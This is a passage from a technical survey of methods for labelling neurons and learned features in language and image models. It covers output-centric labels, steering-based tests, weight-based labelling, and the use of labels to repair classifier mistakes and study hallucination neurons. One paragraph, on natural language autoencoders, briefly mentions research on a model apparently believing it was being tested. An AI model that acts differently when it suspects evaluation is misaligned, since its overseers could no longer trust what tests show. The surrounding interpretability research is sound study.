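W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, with one row per token. LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that step. The result, w, has one entry per token, which is high if the neuron promotes that token and low if the neuron suppresses it.

For example, without the rescaling, if v is (2, −1) and the row for "week" is (1, −0.5), the entry for "week" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5. If the row for "sofa" is (−0.3, 0.9), its entry is −1.5. This neuron would promote "week" and suppress "sofa". Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the 50 tokens with the highest entries and the 50 with the lowest, and it wrote a label for what they had in common.

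The projection treats v as if it went straight to the output, so for a neuron in an early layer, it ignores what later layers do with the signal. Consistent with this, labels from vocabulary projection described outputs less well in early layers than in later ones.

The other method, *token change*, runs the model and measures the effect. The researchers took 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and recorded the logits at every position. They then forced the neuron to a high activation, ran the passages again and computed, for each token t in the vocabulary,

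change(t) = average over all positions of [logit of t with the neuron forced − ordinary logit of t]

GPT-4o mini wrote the label from the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most.

Both methods need far less computation than searching a corpus for the passages that activate each neuron. The researchers estimated that, for all the feed-forward units of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, searching 25,000 short passages takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and about 390 times as much as token change.

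A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives an example of what an output-based label can add. One learned feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", so an input-based label would be about events. The feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". Together, these lists suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". The output-based label would therefore give someone investigating wrong dates in news summaries a reason to examine this feature that the input-based label would not.

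### Testing what a label says about inputs and about outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label in two ways. For the *input test*, they gave a language model the label and had it write five sentences that should activate the unit and five unrelated ones. They took the unit's highest activation in each sentence, and the label passed if the average was higher for the first five than for the unrelated five.

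This test is lenient. A label can pass even if the neuron fires on only one of the five sentences, and "spaniel", "dog" and "animal" would probably all pass for the dog neuron described earlier. Because a neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, even an irrelevant label should pass about half the time. A label for a learned feature is less likely to pass by luck, because the feature usually stays at zero on all ten sentences and a tie counts as a failure. Pass rates for neurons and learned features are therefore not comparable.

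The *output test* uses steering. The researchers gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and let it continue each for up to 25 tokens while they held the unit's activation at a fixed value. They used four values, two positive and two negative, which gave 12 short texts. They produced two more sets of 12 by steering two other units chosen at random. A language model acting as judge then read the label and all three sets and chose which set matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

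The size of the forced activation matters, because a weak push leaves no trace in the text and a strong one produces gibberish. The researchers therefore chose values that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the ordinary probability of token t, q(t) is its probability with the unit forced, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if steering doesn't change the probabilities. The targets for D were 0.25 and 0.5. If a model is evenly split between two next words, a divergence of 0.25 means the split shifts to about 81% and 19%, and 0.5 means it shifts to about 90% and 10%. Doubling the targets on 800 learned features gave similar results but more broken text.

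### What happened with the neurons

Each entry in the table shows what percentage of the 2,560 neurons had a label that passed. The 95% margins of error are at most 1.9 percentage points.

| How the label was made | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| From top activations | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| From top activations, best candidate by simulation score | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 45.8 |
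| Token change | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| One label from all three kinds of evidence | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| Three separate labels joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Labels from top activations scored well on inputs but barely above chance on outputs. Output-centric labels did better on outputs, though the 45.8% for vocabulary-projection labels is still poor, since random guessing would score 33.3%. If the judge either recognised the right set or picked one at random, it recognised the neuron's effect from the label for about 5% of the neurons with top-activation labels and 19% of those with vocabulary-projection labels.

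The second row of the table is the most relevant to explanation scores, because its labels are the ones Choi and colleagues selected by simulation score and published for this model. These labels passed the input test 4.2 points more often than the plain top-activation labels, and the output test 2.1 points more often. The output gain could be chance, since the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points if the two groups were independent samples. The groups contain the same neurons, though, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison might be more precise. Even if the output gain is real, it is less than a quarter of the 8.9 points gained by switching to vocabulary projection. Some of it may also come from the more elaborate process Choi and colleagues used to write their candidate labels, rather than from the scoring.

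Selecting labels by simulation score therefore made them better at describing inputs but left them nearly useless for describing outputs, as one would expect from a score that only measures how well labels predict activations. This result compares two ways of making labels, so it doesn't show whether the engineer should trust a label with a score of 0.8 more than one with 0.3. Testing that would require checking whether, among labels made in the same way, those with higher simulation scores pass the output test more often.

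Output-centric labels are not always better, either. For learned features in the running state of Llama-3.1-8B, labels from top activations passed the output test 71.8% of the time, about as often as token-change labels (72.0%) and more often than vocabulary-projection labels (64.2%). Perhaps those features tend to promote the same words that activate them. Units in feed-forward layers, which include the neurons, generally did worse on the output test than features in the running state. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each feed-forward layer makes only gradual changes, so its units are harder to steer.

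### Combining the two kinds of label

The researchers recommend combining the methods. For learned features in Gemma-2-2B, the best combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. The gains for neurons were much smaller. Joining three labels end to end nearly matched top-activation labels on the input test and vocabulary projection on the output test. But no combination beat vocabulary projection on the output test, and none beat the labels selected by simulation score on the input test. The joined label still describes both inputs and outputs, so the engineer doesn't have to decide in advance which description she will need.

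How much she gains depends on how often the descriptions differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read pairs of labels for 100 learned features in Gemma-2-2B, one from top activations and one from vocabulary projection, and sorted the pairs into four groups:

- In 41% the labels were similar.
- In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, like the feature for events and dates.
- In another 23% the output-centric label was a broader version of the other. For example, one label mentioned bird species and the other birdwatching.
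- In the remaining 13% the researchers saw no clear relation. One such feature had a label about notable places and organisations, and another about self-reflection and purpose.

In about a third of the pairs, an engineer with only the input-based label would have missed a separate part of what the feature does. The researchers included only labels that had passed the tests, so this split can't be generalized to all labels. The split may also differ for neurons, because their input-based labels rarely passed the output test.

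Output-centric labels can also suggest inputs that a corpus search missed. The researchers took 1,850 learned features that had never fired on the reference corpus and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, made from the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses or from its labels. The prompts activated 576 of the features. The successful prompt was a single token after the marker that opens every text in 73% of these cases, and a sentence that a language model had written from the label in only 12%, so the raw token list produced more of the successful prompts than the label did. Because a model may fail on inputs that the labelling corpus hardly contains, an engineer could use the list to look for inputs that activate a suspicious unit.

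### The intervention score

The output test gives a pass or a fail. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a graded alternative, the *intervention score*, which measures how much more plausible a label becomes once a language model has read steered text:

S = average over prompts of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

The scorer receives a passage followed by an unfinished statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and p is the probability the scorer assigns to the label as the completion. If the label "Asia" has a probability of 0.02 after steered text and 0.005 after ordinary text, that prompt adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. A label that is equally probable after both texts adds zero, even if it sounds accurate.

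Steering harder can by itself raise this score, because strong enough steering makes the model produce the same words whatever the prompt, and that effect is easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared features only at the same steering strength, which they defined as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ordinary and steered predictions. For each feature, they adjusted the steering until the divergence was within about 10% of the target.

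The researchers used more natural prompts than "I think". They took passages in which the feature activates, cut each one off at the first token that activates it, and steered from that token onwards for up to eight new tokens. A language model wrote the label from the tokens whose probability rose most in a different set of passages. As a check, the researchers also scored features with each other's labels and features from a random, untrained autoencoder. Both scored lower than the real features with their own labels, so the intervention score measures something about the labels.

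Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this work as finding a negative correlation between several input-based scores and the intervention score. The version published in 2025 supports a narrower claim, that there was a "slight negative correlation" between the intervention score and one input-based score, fuzzing, for learned features in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B. It gives no coefficient. There was little correlation in layer 41. There was also little in the early layers, because nearly all features there had low intervention scores.

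Each feature had two labels. The fuzzing score was for the label written from the passages that activated the feature, and the intervention score was for the label written from the feature's effects. The correlation therefore means that features whose inputs are easy to describe tend, very slightly, to have effects that are harder to describe. It doesn't mean that a label with a high fuzzing score describes outputs badly.

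For example, one feature in the same layer makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the researchers found no simple description of what activates it, and its detection score is only 0.6. An engineer who looked only at features with high detection scores would miss it, even if she were investigating why the model keeps bringing up people's reputations. If neurons behave similarly, setting aside those with low input-based scores would remove some whose effect on the output is easy to describe. Knowing this is more useful to her than knowing whether the correlation is positive or negative, because the correlation is too weak to use for ranking.

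### Labels from the weights

Vocabulary projection needs only the model's weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends this weight-based approach to a unit's inputs. It uses *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with many more units that are rarely active. These units are learned features rather than neurons. Each has one list of weights that determines what activates it and another that determines what it adds to the running state.

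Their method, WeightLens, builds a label as follows.

1. Compare the feature's input weights with the representation of every token, and keep the tokens that match far better than the rest.
2. Find features in earlier layers that are connected to this one by unusually large weights, and add the tokens from their labels.
3. Run each candidate token through the model, and keep only those that activate the feature.
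4. Optionally, add the tokens that vocabulary projection identifies as promoted.

The third step is a useful check because a large weight may not produce an activation in practice. The fourth step has no such check, and the researchers warn that these output tokens may be noisy.

A feature gets a label from the weights only if some token activates it without help from the surrounding text. That was true of 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. For those features, labels from the weights were about as good as labels from activating passages, or better, at helping a language model write sentences that activate the feature, but they were worse at covering everything else that activates it. Features that got no label from the weights tended to get poor labels from activating passages too. Since the weights method takes little compute, the engineer could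 use it as a check and treat a missing label as a warning about other labels for the same feature.

Neither kind of label predicted the effect of steering well, though scores rose somewhat in later layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy. Each transcoder feature, like each neuron, adds a small amount to a running state that many other units also contribute to, so steering one feature seldom changes much. The team suggests intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, and it fits Huang and colleagues' failure to change GPT-2 XL's answers by swapping single neurons, but the scores would also be low if the labels were wrong about the effects.

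A companion method, CircuitLens, looks at particular passages rather than at weights alone. It estimates how much a feature contributed to each token that the model went on to write:

contribution = activation × (effect of one unit of activation on that token's logit)

To compute the second factor, the researchers hold the attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed at their values for that passage. One feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "on" and on certain verbs, which might suggest a label about prepositions. When they traced its contributions, they found that it mainly affected phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

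The method leaves the feature at the activation it naturally had in each passage, so the results don't depend on forcing it to an unusual value. But the method takes a lot of computation, since every generated token needs an extra backward pass through the network. It would also miss any effect the feature has by changing where the model attends. Early layers rarely contributed directly to the output, so the estimate may reveal little about units in those layers.

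### From steered text to an actual mistake

Suppose a model writes "approx. Five" instead of "approx. five", and the engineer suspects the full-stop neuron. Its vocabulary-projection label is "capitalised words", and steering the neuron produces text full of capitals, so the label passes the output test. The neuron may still have little to do with the mistake. Suppose that in the failing sentence the logit of "Five" is 0.5 higher than that of "five", the neuron's activation is 1, and each unit of activation raises "Five" relative to "five" by 0.2. Without the neuron, the logit of "Five" would still be 0.3 higher. If steering forced the activation to 10, the neuron would add 2 to the difference. That could easily change which words the model writes elsewhere, and the judge would see those changes.

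Steering every neuron until its effect on the output is the same size makes this problem worse. This allows a fair comparison of how describable the effects are, but it requires steering weaker neurons harder. A neuron that barely affects the output in normal use can then score as well as one that affects it strongly, so the engineer has to measure the size of the normal effect separately.

She also needs to know whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the concept in its label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish between the two, and their judge read texts from positive and negative steering together. A label about capitals could belong to a neuron that causes unwanted capitals or to one that prevents them, and switching off the second kind would make the mistake more common. The token scores behind the label do show the direction, so she should check them before choosing a repair.

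On 100 learned features, the language model judge's choices passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for human annotators, in this case three graduate students. It outperformed the students, who had to spot subtle differences across dozens of short texts. When six students rated labels directly, they also preferred top-activation labels for inputs and output-centric labels for outputs, though the second preference was weaker than in the automatic test.

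That supports using the judge to compare methods across thousands of units, but a single verdict on one neuron is much weaker evidence. If the judge either recognises the right set or guesses, about 59% of the vocabulary-projection labels that passed for neurons did so by luck, as did about 85% of the top-activation labels that passed. The engineer could repeat the test with new texts and new comparison neurons. If a recognisable label always passes and the guesses are independent, only about 14% of the vocabulary-projection labels that pass three times in a row would do so by luck.

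Repetition would not make a vague label precise, because the judge only has to tell the neuron apart from two random ones. "Punctuation and formatting" might be enough to pick out texts full of capitals if the other sets are about cooking and football. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a related point about tools that describe a model's whole internal state in English. Researchers had used one such tool to argue that a model believed it was being tested. When they steered the model for or against this belief, the tool's measure moved as expected. But the measure would have moved the same way if the state only registered artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting, so steering can show that a state matters without showing which of several descriptions of it is right.

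Some effects also have no natural description in words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of units that track position in the text. If the full-stop neuron counts sentences, its effect might only appear several steps later, when the model either ends the paragraph or continues it. The tokens it promotes most could then look random, and the explainer would either write something vague or describe a coincidental pattern. An incoherent list of tokens is therefore not evidence that the neuron does nothing.

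Even when words do describe the effect, averaging over random text can hide it. For example, the full-stop neuron might raise the logits of capitalised number words by 2 after abbreviations but have no effect on them elsewhere. If abbreviations account for 5% of the positions, token change would give those words an average rise of 0.1. Words that rise by 0.3 everywhere would rank above them, and because only the top 20 words reach the explainer, the label would omit the effect that causes the mistake.

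The engineer can avoid several of these problems by adapting token change to her own failures. Instead of forcing the neuron to a high value on random passages, she would run the model on the sentences it gets wrong, once normally and once with the neuron ablated, and compute

change(t) = average over failing sentences of [ordinary logit of t − logit of t with the neuron ablated]

at the position where the mistake occurs. The neuron keeps its natural activation in the first run, and the result has a size and a direction. In the example, "Five" would rise by only 0.2 relative to "five", which is too little to explain the error. She would repeat the calculation on similar sentences that the model gets right, to see whether the effect is specific to the failures. The same procedure works for an image classifier, with the classes in place of the vocabulary. For the neuron that fires on the printed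 words "airline" and "truck", it could show which class the neuron favours, whereas the label "words and letters" does not.

This version has the usual weaknesses of ablation, including redundancy between neurons, and it requires a collection of failures. It also makes the label less necessary, since the numbers already identify the neuron and its effect. A label is still useful if it lets an investigator predict the outcome of an intervention before running it. Šekrst and Geld take their benchmark from an experiment of this kind on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then suppressed a learned feature labelled "Texas" and put one for California in its place. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, as it should have if the labels were right.

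## Cases in which neuron labels were used to find or repair mistakes

The best-known attempts to find or repair model mistakes with neuron labels date from 2022 to 2024, and most involve image models. In some, researchers found the relevant neurons by searching the labels, while in others they found them by experiment or by measuring effects and added the descriptions afterwards.

### Removing the neurons that detect printed words

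*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports the most complete repair, on the classifier that had learned to read class names printed on its pictures. MILAN labelled 1,024 units, and 300 of them had labels that mentioned text, words or letters. Hernandez and colleagues removed these 300 units one at a time, starting with those whose removal harmed accuracy on held-out pictures least.

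After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading test pictures had risen by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text.

Hernandez and colleagues stopped after removing 13 units because accuracy on the misleading pictures peaked there. An engineer who doesn't yet have such pictures can't choose her stopping point this way. When the researchers used only the held-out pictures and stopped before accuracy on them began to decline permanently, they removed eight units and gained 3.1 points. This smaller gain is the better estimate of what the engineer could expect.

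As a control, the researchers ranked all the units by the same measure of harm, ignoring the labels, and removed the top-ranked ones. Accuracy rose by less than one point, so the labels contributed something that the ranking did not. However, this control is fairly easy to beat, since it mostly removes units that the network hardly needs, whatever they detect. The experiment doesn't show whether using the labels would work better than choosing the units whose activations change most when a word is printed on a clean picture.

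The ordering may also have limited the repair. The held-out pictures resembled the training pictures, so about half of them had the correct class name printed on them. The shortcut gives the right answer on those pictures, so removing a unit that drives it should lower accuracy. The units most responsible for the mistake would then come late in the order, after text detectors that have very little effect. An ordering based on pictures without printed words might have led to a larger improvement with the same 300 labels.

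### Choosing dog neurons by experiment

MAIA, a 2024 agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V model, tests neurons instead of only describing the pictures that activate them most. It usually starts with a neuron's 15 most activating pictures and guesses what the neuron responds to. It then generates or edits pictures to test the guess, measures the neuron's activation on them, and revises the guess if necessary. For example, it can replace the bow tie in a picture and see whether the neuron still fires.

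Its developers tested it in a three-step repair of a classifier that had to distinguish four breeds of dog. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against one type of background. The pairings changed in the test pictures, so a classifier that had learned the backgrounds would name the wrong breed.

1. The developers selected the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer, using a statistical penalty that favours small sets.
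2. MAIA ran experiments on each of the 50 and kept the 22 that it judged to indicate one breed whatever the background.
3. The developers trained a new output step on those 22 neurons, using the original, unbalanced pictures.

The table compares this with other ways of choosing the neurons. "Balanced" means the method also had pictures in which breeds and backgrounds were not correlated.

| Neurons used | Number | Balanced pictures | Test accuracy |
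|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 512 | No | 73.1% |
| Most informative | 50 | No | 77.9% |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | No | 70.5% |
| Most informative | 22 | No | 75.7% |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | No | 83.7% |
| Most informative, penalty tuned on balanced pictures | 147 | Yes | 83.0% |
| Most informative | 22 | Yes | 86.5% |

MAIA's choice beat the other two sets of 22 neurons chosen without balanced pictures, so the gain did not come just from using fewer neurons. These controls are stronger than MILAN's. But the result is better evidence for the usefulness of experiments on neurons than for that of labels, because MAIA selected neurons after testing their responses to new pictures. A label written from the top 15 pictures might not have led to the same selection.

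MAIA also had an image generator, which the statistical methods lacked. It could produce a breed against an unusual background, the kind of picture missing from the training data. An engineer with the same generator could make a small balanced set of pictures and use it directly. The last row of the table suggests that this might work at least as well, although real balanced pictures may be better than generated ones.

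In a second experiment, MAIA looked for biases in an ImageNet classifier by generating pictures of a class and checking which of them received a low probability. This method uses only the classifier's output, so it needs no neuron labels. The developers call the experiment exploratory and say it found only broad categories of failure. They also warn that MAIA tends to look for confirmation of its first guess, draws conclusions from small samples, and needs human supervision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later agent with a similar task, which searches for features that raise or lower a classifier's confidence while the object stays in the picture. Its instructions give the example of a dog classifier that gives white dogs higher scores. If such agents can identify the condition under which a classifier fails from its outputs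 alone, engineers have less need for neuron labels at that stage.

### Predicting mistakes that nobody has seen yet

Labels can also suggest where to look for failures. Hernandez and colleagues labelled the neurons of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and ranked them by how much the words in each label differed in meaning. One neuron near the top had a label that mentioned both animals and vehicles. Its weights into the output layer strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep", so the researchers guessed that a vehicle might push the classifier towards an animal. When they pasted a military vehicle from one picture into an unrelated one, the classifier answered "amphibian". Mu and Andreas had earlier built similar pictures.

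The label described what activates the neuron, but only the weights showed which answers it would favour, so an engineer would need both to make this prediction. The case also consists of a few chosen pictures, which makes it an illustration rather than a measurement. Any large object pasted into a picture might confuse a classifier, so a fair test would also paste in objects the label doesn't mention and compare how often each kind produces one of the predicted wrong answers.

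Removing neurons with such mixed labels reduced the classifier's overall accuracy less than removing random ones, so a search that began with the neurons most important to overall accuracy would tend to miss them. But accuracy fell quickly when the researchers removed neurons whose labels contained many adjectives or prepositions.

Gandelsman and colleagues went further in 2024, using descriptions of neurons' effects on the output to build images that CLIP misclassifies. These descriptions already contain the information that Hernandez and colleagues had to get from the weights. The engineer would want to know how much more often CLIP misclassifies these images than images of the same objects made without the descriptions. Image generators sometimes make strange pictures anyway, and CLIP might misclassify some of those too.

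Hernandez and colleagues also searched the neuron labels of 12 classifiers whose training pictures had blurred faces. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in the same kinds of model trained on ordinary pictures. Some of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to female faces or Asian faces. This is useful to anyone who expected blurring to prevent models from learning about faces. But the researchers did not measure how these neurons affected the classifiers' answers, so the audit gives a reason to look for biased errors without showing that there are any.

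### Explaining why a model ranks 9.11 above 9.8

The neuron labels that Choi and colleagues published in 2024 let people search and steer a model's internal activity in ordinary language through Monitor, an interface from the same research group, Transluce. One use of Monitor was to explain why a chat model ranks 9.11 above 9.8.

Neuron labels could suggest a cause that is hard to see from the wrong answer alone. In a calendar, 11 September comes after 8 September, and in the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. If many of the neurons active on the question had labels about dates or Bible verses, the engineer might suspect that the model was treating the numbers as one of these. The engineer could then test whether the model does better on pairs that cannot be dates or verses, such as 9.1143 and 9.8, and whether switching off the suspected neurons corrects the answer more often than switching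 off the same number of other neurons.

The labels alone would be weak evidence, because so many neurons are available. Suppose that one label in 1,000 mentions dates or Bible verses, and that a tenth of all neurons are active on any given question. Of the 458,752 neurons in the database, about 46 would then be active and have such a label even if they had nothing to do with the mistake. Someone who looks for an explanation among the active neurons will probably find one. She should check whether neurons with these labels are active more often on questions the model gets wrong than on similar questions it gets right.

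In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace which feed-forward neurons contribute to a behaviour. They report that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as the features learned by sparse autoencoders. With this method, an engineer can first select the neurons that seem to favour the wrong answer and then read only their labels. Gradients only approximate each neuron's effect, so she would still have to change those neurons' activations to confirm it.

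### What part the scores played

Explanation scores had little to do with which neurons the researchers examined in these cases. MILAN does use a score, but only to choose the wording of each label. For a neuron whose most activating picture regions are E, it looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose that "objects" and "words and letters" are equally likely descriptions of the regions, with a probability of 0.02, but that people use "objects" for 5% of all neurons and "words and letters" for 0.1%. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −3.3 and "words and letters" scores −2.5, so MILAN prefers the more specific label.

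Once each neuron had its label, the search for "text", "word" or "letter" treated all matches alike. Apart from the ordering by harm, a text neuron with a poorly fitting label was as likely to be removed as one with an excellent label. The repair's success therefore shows that the labels' content was useful, but not that higher-scoring labels were more useful than the others.

The difference matters to an engineer who sorts by score. Suppose that 30 of the 1,024 units drive the mistake and that all 30 are among the 300 with labels about text. Choosing from those 300 instead of from all the units raises her chance of picking a responsible one from 3% to 10%. But if 15 are in the higher-scoring half of the 300 and 15 in the lower-scoring half, her chance is 10% in either half, so sorting by score doesn't help her. Removing 13 units from each half and comparing the results would have tested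 this with little extra work.

MAIA's developers tested how well its labels fit by measuring neurons' activations on pictures generated from the labels. On 100 neurons from each of three image models, MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's and often about as well as labels by human experts. The developers also built 85 artificial neurons with known correct labels. When people compared MAIA's and MILAN's labels for these neurons with the correct ones, they preferred MAIA's 73% of the time.

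The better labels and the successful repair of the dog classifier came from separate experiments on different networks. Nobody repeated the repair with MILAN's labels in place of MAIA's judgements, so it is unclear whether better labels helped. In Monitor, each neuron came with the label that had scored highest among several candidates. Showing that this selection helped would require a comparison with explanations based on the lower-scoring candidates.

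A case from 2026 has the same gap. *LINE* labels features of six ImageNet classes. The classifier relies heavily on spurious features for three of these classes and mainly on core features for the other three. The labels sometimes differ from those of DEXTER, another labelling method. For one feature of a class without bias, *LINE* gives "golfcart" and DEXTER gives "tractor", and for another they give "pickup" and "truck". People had already marked which features were spurious, so the comparison shows whether a label makes sense for a known feature. It doesn't show which label would better predict the classifier's errors, which an engineer with an undiagnosed fault would want to know.

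### Choosing neurons without labels

If the engineer has enough examples of the mistake, she can look for neurons that are more active when the model is wrong. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, do this for the neurons just before a classifier's last layer. For neuron i and class y, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified examples of y − median activation on correctly classified examples of y

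using the size of the activation and ignoring its sign. If δ is above zero for any class, they set the neuron to zero and retrain the last layer without it.

One test uses pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures are on water, so the model tends to misclassify a waterbird on land. A neuron that detects land will be active on many of these errors and barely active on most correctly classified waterbirds. If its median activation is 0.8 on the errors and 0.1 on the correct answers, δ is 0.7 and the method removes the neuron. The method doesn't require anyone to know that the background is the problem or to describe what the neuron detects.

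The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. The middle column is the control, for which Zheng and colleagues retrained the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each class but kept all the neurons.

| Task | Original model | Retraining only | Retraining with neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
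| Blond or other hair | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| Toxic or harmless comment | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

Removing the neurons made a large difference for hair colour and a moderate one for birds and sentence pairs. For toxic comments, almost all of the improvement came from retraining. Without the control, the method would have seemed to gain 25 points there instead of about one. The repairs also lowered average accuracy on the bird pictures from 97.3% to 94.4%.

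The choice of pictures used to find suspicious neurons also mattered. When the researchers used pictures that the model had trained on, accuracy on the worst bird group reached only 78.0%. They suggest that the model had memorised patterns in those pictures, so its errors on them were less informative than its errors on new ones. Weakening the neurons without removing them did not help. In a version for hair colour that also retrained on some of the held-out pictures, removing the neurons completely gave 87.3% accuracy on the worst group, reducing their activations to a fifth gave 71.5%, and leaving them alone gave 73.0%. The retrained layer could probably compensate for a weaker signal by giving it more weight.

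These gains are larger than MILAN's 4.9 points, but the two methods were applied to different faults. MILAN's repair only removed units, while *NeuronTune* also retrained the last layer. A fair comparison would use both ways of choosing neurons on one classifier, remove the same number each time, and retrain in both cases or in neither. It might show that labels add nothing when many errors are available.

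Labels are more likely to be useful before errors appear. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) points out that a model may classify every available picture correctly by relying on a spurious feature. For example, if all the waterbirds in an engineer's pictures are on water, a neuron that detects water will help classify all of them and won't be associated with errors, so choosing neurons by their association with errors would miss it. *Salient ImageNet* selects the five neurons, out of 2,048, that contribute most to each class and asks people whether each one responds to the object itself or to something that accompanies it, which error counts cannot show.

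The person or program that describes a neuron still has to see pictures that show the model's bias. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), the pictures that activated output neurons most did not show a bias that the researchers knew the model had learned, but pictures with middling activations did.

Engineers can also repair a model without selecting neurons. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes finding a direction, a weighted combination of neurons, that represents the unwanted concept. This requires examples of the concept but no knowledge of what any neuron does. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, compare a faulty input with a cleaned copy to decide which layer to edit, and report good results with as few as one cleaned example.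 That example could be a misread picture with the printed word removed.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Choosing neurons by their association with errors is also risky, because a neuron can predict a mistake without being its distinct cause. Gao and colleagues (2025) claimed that a very small set of neurons is responsible for *hallucinations*, a language model's false or unsupported statements. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on two versions of Google's Gemma model, one general and one medical.

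Each model answered questions from three collections, ten times per question. Questions were kept only if all ten answers were right or none was. A simple classifier then learned to tell the two kinds apart from the contributions of 348,160 neurons, under a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The two to ten neurons with non-zero weights in each run were the supposed hallucination neurons.

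The general model's classifier predicted errors well in some cases. It rated a random wrong answer higher than a random right one 97% of the time on biomedical questions, 81% on trivia and 63% on a collection of web questions. Guessing would give 50%. These figures may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers left out every question that the model got right only some of the time.

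To test whether the neurons caused the errors, the researchers set the neurons' activations to zero and asked 500 further questions, repeating this with five random seeds. Accuracy fell, but it should have risen if the neurons produced hallucinations.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Neurons set to zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
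| Medical model, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect, because the drops in accuracy were statistically significant and interfering with random neurons did not reproduce them. But the effect is small. On the trivia questions, interfering with random neurons already lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so only one point of the 2.4-point drop was specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared the altered model with the unchanged one, so it did not test that remaining point. The interference also made the model less accurate, which is the opposite of what someone trying to reduce hallucinations wants. Perhaps the neurons respond to something that accompanies errors, such as an obscure subject, and the model needs that information to answer well.

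The selected neurons were also hard to distinguish from others. Of the 22 neurons in the checks on the general model, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. The classifier can choose arbitrarily between similar neurons because its penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 from them. The penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron is selected. A penalty on squared weights would be half as large if the weight were split equally, so the classifier would tend to use both neurons.

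The researchers therefore checked how much the selection depended on such accidents. They repeated it on five resampled versions of the data and measured the overlap between each pair of selected sets by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in at least one. They also counted how many of the selected neurons still ranked near the top under the squared penalty.

| Questions (general model) | Neurons selected | With a close substitute | Overlap between resamples | Kept under squared penalty |
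|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten would share about six neurons. Sets found using different collections of questions overlapped even less. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron appeared in all three sets. The classifier trained on trivia still detected errors on biomedical questions, scoring 87%. The information that predicts hallucinations therefore seems to be spread over many correlated neurons, and each run of the method picks out a few of them.

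If an engineer labeled one of these neurons "hallucination", the label would have high predictive accuracy, but the neuron would be a poor target for repair. She should be equally careful with neurons from *NeuronTune*, because its δ also measures association, although retraining without those neurons did improve the answers. Before she calls a neuron the source of a mistake, she should repeat the selection on fresh data, look for close substitutes, and compare the repair with the same intervention on other neurons from the same layers. She should also test abilities unrelated to the mistake. Cavus and colleagues did not run this last check, and they acknowledge that the drop in accuracy could come from general damage to the model.

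## Direct comparisons of scores with usefulness

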